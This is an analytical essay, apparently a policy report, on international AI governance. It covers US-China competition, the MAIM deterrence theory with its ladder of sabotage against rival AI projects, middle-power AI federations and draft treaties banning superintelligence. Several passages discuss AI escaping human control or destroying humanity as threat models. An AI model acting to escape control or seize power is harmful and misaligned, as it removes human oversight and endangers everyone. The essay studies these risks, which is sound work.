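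No treaty is necessary at the start. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow. National laws would thus produce joint US–Chinese leadership.

Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI. He and Tegmark disagree about how soon developers can make it safe, and about what China would do if America held back. The second disagreement matters even if the danger is very great, because American restraint can't prevent a disaster that a Chinese company causes. Tegmark argues that no government wants its own companies to build something uncontrollable. Amodei wrote in January that authoritarian countries would keep going, since nobody could make them stop.

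Some evidence supports each view. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency and internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control and that its development needs monitoring. Yet Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models, such as Kimi K3. The official concern about control makes Chinese restraint more plausible than Amodei allowed in January. But Tegmark's plan requires Beijing to forbid AGI while China is behind, which is a lot to ask of a government that suspects the rules are meant to stop it from catching up.

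### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that is losing the race can also sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring a devastating reply. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

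*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival that is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. It could also keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to dominate every other state and even neutralise their nuclear weapons. Either outcome would threaten the weaker state's survival, so the paper expects that state to try to stop the project before finding out which one occurs.

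The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Each side threatens to climb a ladder of attacks on the other's project:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices and offices.
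2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs, steal the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and their power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons strike the same targets.
5. The conflict widens to many data centres, or to targets unconnected with AI.

The threat works only if the defender can't protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. So each side should expect to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and should not start one.

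A state can use the threat of sabotage sensibly only if it can tell whether a rival's data centres are running a project that could upset the balance or only serving ordinary customers. Espionage provides some of this information. The threat also gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry these out, reporting whether a site complies without revealing its code.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff already exists by default, but that governments have to maintain it. They want governments to tell each other which attacks might follow which provocations, build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and agree not to fortify their AI projects. They model this agreement on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so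 that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Joint off-switches could make the standoff more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept more verification, which would let them proceed with less risk of attack.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

The red line would be hard to define because AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. According to Amodei, AI had started to improve itself across the industry by September 2026. If so, the process that MAIM treats as a trigger had begun in several companies at once, though not in the fully autonomous form that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. That month, US security agencies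 publicly accused Chinese developers of copying American models, not of sabotaging them. This proves little, since any sabotage might have stayed secret, but a country that learns from its rival's models has some reason to leave them running.

A related difficulty is that satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. The same data centre may be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research at night. A state could miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one. If progress did become ten times faster, it would also have less time to decide.

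The threat of sabotage may not deter a country even if sabotage usually works. A country that launches a nuclear attack expects to lose its cities, but under MAIM a country caught racing may lose only some chips and a few months of work, and can try again. If sabotage stops any one attempt 80% of the time, a country that tries three times has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Threats higher on the escalation ladder would make trying riskier, but they are less believable because bombing an American or Chinese data centre means attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, which means deterrence would depend mostly on cyberattacks.

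Cyberattacks carry their own risk of escalation. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it hides sabotage and limits the diplomatic damage. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. And once both governments expect secret sabotage, either may blame an ordinary fault on the other and retaliate. An agreed escalation ladder would help only if both sides also agreed on where they stood on it.

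Amodei has a different objection to any balance of power. Even if no country could overpower the others, each government could use AI to repress its own people, and the world might settle into autocratic spheres like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He is also not confident that deterrence would hold, because a country might be taken over through AI surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. That worry applies to MAIM's threats as well. But Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger argument about a rush for dominance, because a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to wait while the other side completes its lead.

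### When relations break down

A leading coalition would lose little if talks with China stopped, because its lead depends on its own chips. Broad sanctions would extend the restrictions that Amodei already wants, and he would expect the other bloc to fall behind, at least until it could make enough chips itself. War is less predictable, since fighting over Taiwan could stop TSMC's factories and cut off the coalition's chip supply. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to build chip plants at home partly for this reason. Quarrels among the coalition's members could also disrupt its supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States.

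MAIM has no shared organisation to save, and the standoff is supposed to continue on fear alone, but it would become more dangerous as the breakdown worsened. If talks stopped, inspections would probably stop too, and each side would have to act on what its spies could find. Broad sanctions would remove another restraint, because a country that no longer buys its rival's AI services loses less by attacking the data centres that provide them. In a war, those data centres would be targets anyway.

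The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. It survived the worst years of the late Cold War and ended only when the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could check the other's missile defences by satellite without its permission. Satellites can't check a training run in the same way, so a similar agreement on AI would depend much more on inspectors whom the other side could expel.

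## The case for a third federation of middle powers

A leading American coalition and a standoff between two rivals would both leave most countries buying their AI from someone else. Middle powers could instead build it together. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them at Davos to cooperate against coercion by the great powers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* soon applied the idea to AI, proposing an EU-led club with partners such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In February Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI research, talent and secure compute and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*. The alliance is the closest thing to a third group so far, but the declaration is only a statement of intent.

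The idea gained force after the American order in June against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, finds the motive more worrying than the order itself. He writes that Washington was concerned about cybersecurity at home and never seriously considered the effect on its allies. It's harder for allies to bargain over a side effect than over a policy directed at them.

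### The plan to build a frontier model together

The fullest plan is a blueprint that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They call middle powers "AI bridge powers" but don't name the founding members.

Proponents of a third federation argue that a country without its own frontier model must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best versions, raise prices or cut off the service. If it avoids those systems, it falls behind countries that use them in industry, science and war.

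Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways of getting frontier AI. Closed foreign models are cheap at first, but the supplier can restrict them. Open-weight models reduce this dependency, but they lag behind, and governments may block future releases they consider dangerous. A national champion would be expensive and would probably lag too. They conclude that only a joint project could be competitive, independent and affordable at once.

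The partners would begin with computers that Europe already owns or plans to build. These include Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 graphics chips, and five "gigafactories" that were to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Data centres in different countries could share some of the training, although large single sites have an advantage. The partners would also split the cost of expert-labelled data, the hardest kind to get.

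The blueprint's main figure on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they have spent twenty years in California. It shows how many researchers the partners could try to bring home, but not how many would come.

The project would have only a few core sites, so not every member would host one. As at CERN, members could contribute different amounts of money, equipment, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could vary accordingly. Governments would supervise, but appointed managers would make most decisions without waiting for consensus. Abecassis and colleagues expect joint ownership to protect access, because members with different interests would struggle to agree on withholding a model. The same differences could stop them from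 agreeing on a site or a budget, and the blueprint doesn't propose voting shares or a total cost.

### What it would cost to keep up

The blueprint projects costs by extrapolating past trends. It starts with the cost of two models by the American company xAI, then assumes that leading training runs become 2.4 times as expensive each year and leading clusters 1.9 times. This puts the cost of a leading training run at about $1.15 billion in 2026. Amodei had expected $5 billion to $10 billion, an estimate the blueprint includes in its notes.

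Europe could just about afford one leading cluster at the projected 2028 price of $20.6 billion. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, reports that the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. The Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from investors. Together that is about $35 billion, but split across seven sites it is $5 billion each, about a quarter of the price of a leading cluster. The first sites should open around mid-2028, later than the 2027 opening Abecassis and colleagues expected.

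A cluster is only part of the expense. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole programme over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
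| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the project's own research | 3 |

The total is about $500 billion, or $125 billion a year. Leicht says his chip and data-centre figures could be well off, though he trusts their order of magnitude. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The annual figure of $125 billion is less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings says five American companies may spend in 2026. Brookings estimates that even a programme focused on industry would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds would provide only tens of billions.

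Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partners needn't match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier for much less, and a new method might make scale less important. Leicht answers that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and leave out the experiments before it, the training after it and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. If there is a better method, he thinks a company with more chips and researchers will probably find it first.

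Leicht's argument is the stronger one. The blueprint makes a good case that the partners could train a capable model, but its case that they could stay at the frontier is weak. South Korea shows how far a determined middle power can get alone. By its science ministry's count, it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings judges that none of the Korean models equals the best American or Chinese ones.

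A joint model some months behind the frontier could keep hospitals and ministries running if access to the best models were briefly interrupted, the kind of cutoff that has actually occurred. Leicht, who doesn't address that case, thinks such a model wouldn't be worth having. If Washington locks away the frontier, a follower can no longer study or distil the best models, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. Chinese open-weight models already offer much of the same protection against short interruptions at very low cost, however, so a joint model would be worth the money mainly for work in which governments won't trust a Chinese one.

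### Industry instead of the frontier

Brookings builds its proposal around that kind of work. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool resources for things that need scale, such as large training runs, computers and testing, while each keeps control of its own applications. The countries would concentrate on power grids, railways, hospitals and defence, where a buyer may reject a Chinese controller however low its price.

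The federation would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. South Korea would add memory chips, and Europe would add money and customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing even a small part of that to the project would give it revenue without a new tax. Public services might then have to use inferior products. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the extra cost of choosing a home supplier a "sovereignty premium".

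Members of the federation would get access based on what they contributed, and large spending would need a supermajority, so no single country could block it. Brookings bases this design on two European precedents. Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders, succeeded. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had committees and standards but little capital and no product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

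This plan is more realistic than a race to the frontier, but both depend on American chips. Noetra's cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could stop its expansion.

### The alternative of staying in between

Other writers think middle powers can do better without a group of their own. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that they can gain influence from the distrust between the United States and China. Even developers can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and risk reports instead. Washington and Beijing can't easily check each other's claims about AI either. A technically capable country that both of them trust could therefore carry out the checks and help to reconcile their rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies:

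- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for security. It won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories.
- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different powers on different subjects, and offers audit and certification methods that fit several sets of rules.
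- India acts as an interpreter between groups with different values. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion.

The Korean case is also a warning that privileges granted by Washington may not last. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was hinting that it might cancel the waivers. South Korea had also won a place in the most trusted tier of an American rule on chip exports. Washington then announced that it would not enforce that rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

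Tran acknowledges that three cases are few and doesn't claim a full causal theory. The best evidence of brokerage would be an audit that both Washington and Beijing accepted, and none of the cases includes one. All three countries have joined Pax Silica, and none is known to have joined WAICO. They can still act as brokers if Pax Silica allows it, but they are no longer equally distant from both sides.

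Advice to middle powers varies with their circumstances. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI competition*, recommends balance for Southeast Asia, because countries seen as belonging to one side have fewer options and face more danger. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to rely on American models but negotiate for the same capabilities Americans get, using its minerals and data centres as leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths. All three positions assume that great powers will keep their promises or at least face consequences for breaking them.

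### What policy documents can tell us

Liu's article comes from a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy that has tried to measure how far countries' approaches differ. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports the project's analysis of 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the African Union, the G20, APEC and ASEAN. The researchers found similar goals, including accountable algorithms, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security, although they had reason to expect a split along geopolitical lines.

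Methods for making AI decisions open to challenge differ a great deal. APEC relies on human officials to authorise the decisions, while ASEAN requires that citizens know when AI affects them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 sets common principles that each member applies in its own way. Under what Turbov calls "functional equivalence", governments could accept each other's safeguards if they protect people equally well, without adopting identical rules. He expects such cooperation to survive political turbulence because it comes from shared problems rather than a negotiated bargain.

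The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Turbov mentions nine bodies but names eight, and he doesn't explain how the researchers decided that two documents had the same goal. The bodies also didn't develop their goals independently. The United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20, and according to Turbov the G20 endorsed principles that the OECD had written, so some of the agreement may come from overlapping membership and copying.

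Official documents are also a poor guide to alignment, because they contain what governments are willing to endorse in public. Two governments can both support data protection and still refuse to sell each other chips. The shared goals that Turbov lists don't include control of compute or joint model development, which would require a country to commit itself. Export licences, public purchases and votes are better evidence of which side a country is on.

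### Singapore and the European Union under pressure

Singapore helped found Pax Silica but has tried not to choose a side. In May 2026 the Trump administration assured it that membership did not require it to choose one, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 9 September, less than a month after reports of the draft letter, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that the government was considering an invitation to WAICO. She said the government judged each initiative by its aims and by Singapore's interests, and that comparing the two groups directly was not very meaningful, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026).

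The main pressure came from US controls on chip exports. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with the other Pax Silica founders on 15 November. The next day, the US Department of Commerce announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. It can apply to chips already installed, according to National Law Review, so a data centre may need American permission to take on a new customer.

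Singapore evidently got no exemption for belonging to Pax Silica. WAICO membership doesn't explain the list either, since Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined but Singapore had not. Washington was looking at where chips went. The rule also makes it harder for countries on the list to become independent. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report their shipments, but national AI projects that want to own their chips are among those affected, according to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Customers who rent from an American cloud company face less disruption.

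Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. On 1 December Helberg said trustworthy partners would keep their access and that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. This resembles the role Tran describes, except that Singapore would be checking on behalf of one side.

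China can make demands too. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China has retaliated against South Korean, Australian and Japanese companies over their governments' decisions. A company in Singapore might therefore have to break one power's rules to obey the other's. Ng warns in *What the great powers demand of Singapore* that such demands could come all at once in a war.

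The EU is in a similar position with a much larger market. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Three weeks later it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Brookings calls the proposed act a small step that may not change what authorities buy. According to Chatham House, the EU has also failed to spread its AI rules abroad as it had hoped, because many governments care more about investment. Its best remaining leverage is in the Netherlands.

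### Lithography as leverage

Leading AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon and are made only by ASML. Leicht wants a middle-power project to use these machines as a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling the project chips, its members would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. The demand would be easier to grant because the members would be asking only to keep buying chips. Leicht still considers the plan highly risky, because it would use up leverage that could otherwise secure access to American models.

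The threat has several weaknesses. Chipmakers could keep using their existing machines, so an embargo would slow new factories long before it reduced the current supply of chips, unless ASML also stopped maintaining those machines. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose cooperation Europe needs, would suffer first. The United States could retaliate, since ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. Europe also has little left to threaten China with, because the Netherlands already keeps EUV machines from it.

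Caixin Global argues that the leverage works only if the EU uses it as a whole, and that Europe is now giving it to Washington for little in return. The leverage would disappear if China learned to make such machines itself. Brookings opposes using it as a threat, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to present each side's ability to hurt the other as a reason for both to show restraint.

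The threat of stopping lithography exports could probably help deter a complete ban on chip sales, which would be openly hostile and would hurt both sides. It would do much less against the kind of pressure Singapore faces. European governments are unlikely to stop ASML's exports over an American licence that is three months late, but a series of such delays could cripple a project that is racing to catch up.

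### What a third federation would need

The members would have to fear the same thing. Canada worries about American tariffs and coercion, while Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against their neighbours. This helps explain why Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and considers Japan, South Korea and Britain unlikely to join reliably, whereas Brookings would start with Japan and South Korea and present the project as compatible with Pax Silica. Another cutoff like the one in June could bring these countries closer together, but a generous American offer to one of them could divide them. Leicht therefore wants members to hand over most of their money and equipment in advance, with no way for a defector to take it back.

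They would also need enough compute for whatever they chose to build. Noetra's 27,500 chips are a reasonable start for industrial models, but Leicht's frontier project would need about a hundred times as many. He doubts that governments will pay for it and in practice would prefer that they negotiate access and make American companies depend on allied suppliers. A narrower industrial group therefore looks more likely than a third frontier power.

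Finally, the suppliers would have to keep selling chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that sufficient computing power means American chips in practice. Stockpiles, more efficient models and chips from Samsung or Japan's Rapidus could reduce the danger of a cutoff, but Brookings doesn't expect them to close the gap at the frontier. So a third federation could form only if the United States tolerated it for the several years needed to fill its data centres.

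Once it had done so, it would be harder to shut down. Suspended talks between Washington and Beijing would hardly affect it. Under broad sanctions, each government might insist that the federation stop serving the other's companies, and a war over Taiwan could end deliveries of new chips. The members could still run the models and machines they already owned for as long as they had power and spare parts. Countries that rented access would depend on a supplier at war.

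## The case for a single global body

The argument for a single global body is that it could restrain the two leading countries, the United States and China. It has three premises: some dangers of AI cross borders, rivals in a race take risks that neither would take alone, and only a body that includes both countries can stop them from taking those risks. A third federation would add another AI developer without restraining either country.

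### Dangers that cross borders

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI by itself. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

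Some of the figures people cite for a single global body are weak evidence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, mentions 11,079 cyberattacks in the EU between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322, about 3%, hit more than one member state. The others may still have come from abroad, but the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

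National law can deal with most harm from AI, such as bias in a hiring system or a crash by a driverless car. It is not enough for a smaller set of dangers, which includes an engineered pandemic and an AI system that escapes human control. These dangers are a stronger argument for a global body with a narrow mandate than for one that regulates AI in general.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the most extreme danger. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and argues that anyone who built it anywhere would endanger everyone. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Experts disagree about how likely this danger is. In a 2023 survey of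 researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, and most gave a lower figure. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already take strict measures against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

### Why rivals race

A race can trap countries that would all prefer to stop. Suppose a country gains 20 points by dominating its rival and loses 20 by being dominated. Each country that races also adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose 200 points each, an average loss of 10 each. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 20 − 10 = 10 and the other loses 20 + 10 = 30. If both race, neither dominates and each loses 20. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −20 instead of 0.

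The trap disappears if a disaster would take more than 400 points from a country, because the country would then lose more by racing than it would gain by dominating. It would hold back even if its rival did not. This is close to Tegmark's view that governments will restrain their own companies out of self-interest. A global body is most useful to governments that fear a disaster enough to want the other side to stop, but not enough to stop alone.

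The current American government does not seem to fear an AI disaster much. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A government that puts the chance of disaster near zero has little reason to make a deal, however well designed.

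### Why both leaders, and at what cost

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint US–Chinese pause might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. A longer pause would therefore require both countries to take part and to have the power to enforce it on everyone else.

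Such power could be dangerous. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February that centralising AI in the name of safety raises the risk of "tyrannical control", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their scheme, but think going without it would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence.

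That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, countries would accept foreign inspectors and limits on research for little benefit. A council run by the US and Chinese governments would also do more to protect them from each other than to protect anyone else from them.

### MAGIC, an early design

The first detailed designs would have concentrated AI development in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory with exclusive permission to build advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used in training. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and governments would keep AI chips from states that did not join.

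The laboratory would be in a neutral country (the paper suggests Singapore) and isolated from the internet. It would begin with safer versions of existing models and narrow scientific tools, and move on to more powerful systems only after proving the earlier ones safe. All members would share the benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged several problems with the plan. Compute might stop being a good measure of a model's capability. A single laboratory could slow safety research, so they considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Wide membership would make secrets harder to keep. They did not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

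MAGIC is now mainly of historical interest because its laboratory could no longer start with a monopoly. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above MAGIC's limit, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published many of them.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would bar everyone, including an international laboratory, from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which could take decades.

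An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. Other powers might join the Council later, but a small Council could change the rules faster.

| Activity | Permission |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
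| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Yes |
| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored data centre |
| Running existing models | Yes |

The agreement's limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount they need falls by a factor of three each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, then in four years the same cluster could train a model as good as the two-year one in nine days.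 The agreement therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared data centres. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would then help show whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Officials would check compliance with the ban on research by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough to track.

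Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Both countries' intelligence agencies would keep making their own checks, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-seat council that can approve an inspection by simple majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected states. Neither leader could block an inspection alone, but both would find this treaty harder to sign than one that gave them a veto.

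### Outsiders, enforcement and withdrawal

Under the MIRI agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that did not join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, though members could withdraw that access too. These terms are meant to encourage states to join, but some might still gain more by staying out.

If any state appeared to be building ASI, members could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. This resembles MAIM, the deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, but adds a legal procedure. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after a rival has bombed its data centres. The Council would review each action, but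 because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, a formula from earlier arms control treaties. During those months it would have to disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or put them under the Council's control. That might work for a small country, but nobody could make the United States surrender most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

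The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But a year later, according to Amodei, AI had begun to speed up its own development. Inspectors would now need to check what people were using the models for, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement. They sketch a gradual route in which the two governments start with joint declarations and information sharing, then notify each other of large training runs, and later negotiate binding limits while testing ways to verify them.

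### One organisation or several

Governments that wanted restraint could also divide the work among several organisations. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed this choice using the history of trade, climate and other international agreements.

A central organisation has more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to correct this. A single organisation also costs less to run and to attend, which helps poorer states and civil society groups take part.

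But large organisations take a long time to create. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, whereas the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A council of two would avoid much of this delay by giving other countries little say. Central bodies also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations weak so that the United States could join, but the United States later left.

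Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central organisation may fail to adapt when the technology changes, and that lobbyists need to capture only one body. A public failure may also discredit better proposals that come later. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

A breakdown between members makes this brittleness more dangerous. Suppose each of five shared functions has a 70% chance of surviving a crisis. If one organisation performs all five and survives or fails as a whole, there is a 30% chance of losing everything. With five separate organisations that fail independently, the chance is about 0.2%. The real advantage of separate organisations would be smaller, because a crisis between Washington and Beijing would hit all five at once.

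Splitting functions among separate organisations helps only if each function is useful by itself. An incident hotline is useful without any other institution. A ban on superintelligence needs all its parts, since chip tracking achieves little if research continues unchecked, and a training limit achieves little without inspectors. If five independent organisations each ran one essential part of the ban, and each had a 70% chance of surviving, the whole ban would have only a 17% chance of surviving. Governments that want both a ban and a hotline should keep the ban in one organisation and run the hotline separately.

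The effect of a diplomatic breakdown on the MIRI agreement would depend on how serious the breakdown was. If Washington and Beijing suspended talks, the bans would stay in force because lifting them takes consensus, but so does tightening them. The head of the technical body can change a training limit in an emergency, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it. If secret research continued, a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable models.

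Broad sanctions could keep inspectors from travelling and stop the two governments' payments, which fund the whole budget at first. In a war, each side could use the other's data centre declarations as a target list. Both would still have their chips, so either could resume training quickly.

### What would make restraint harder

Waiting for better relations has its own cost. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, assumes that the most plausible route is a US–Chinese deal to which each country brings its allies. Three geopolitical changes would make this harder:

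- AI development spreads to more countries, so that more governments have to agree.
- More states act independently of both Washington and Beijing, so that the two can no longer bring others into a deal.
- The United States and China go to war. This would end even basic diplomacy and give both sides a reason to build more powerful AI for military use.

On this reasoning, two disciplined blocs would be a better starting point for a global body than many independent AI powers, because two leaders could negotiate for everyone. Existing groups are not that disciplined. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Singapore has considered doing the same.

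A middle-power federation with its own frontier model would be another party to satisfy. Barnett also recommends limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and giving them remote access to a few large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to track but deepen the dependence that middle powers want to escape.

Barnett considers geopolitical changes difficult to reverse, but thinks that governments that refuse inspections could still change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Technical changes, such as the discovery of a cheaper training method or the publication of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to undo. Relations could therefore recover too late for a treaty to work. Barnett gives no probabilities for any of this and admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

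### The American and Chinese positions

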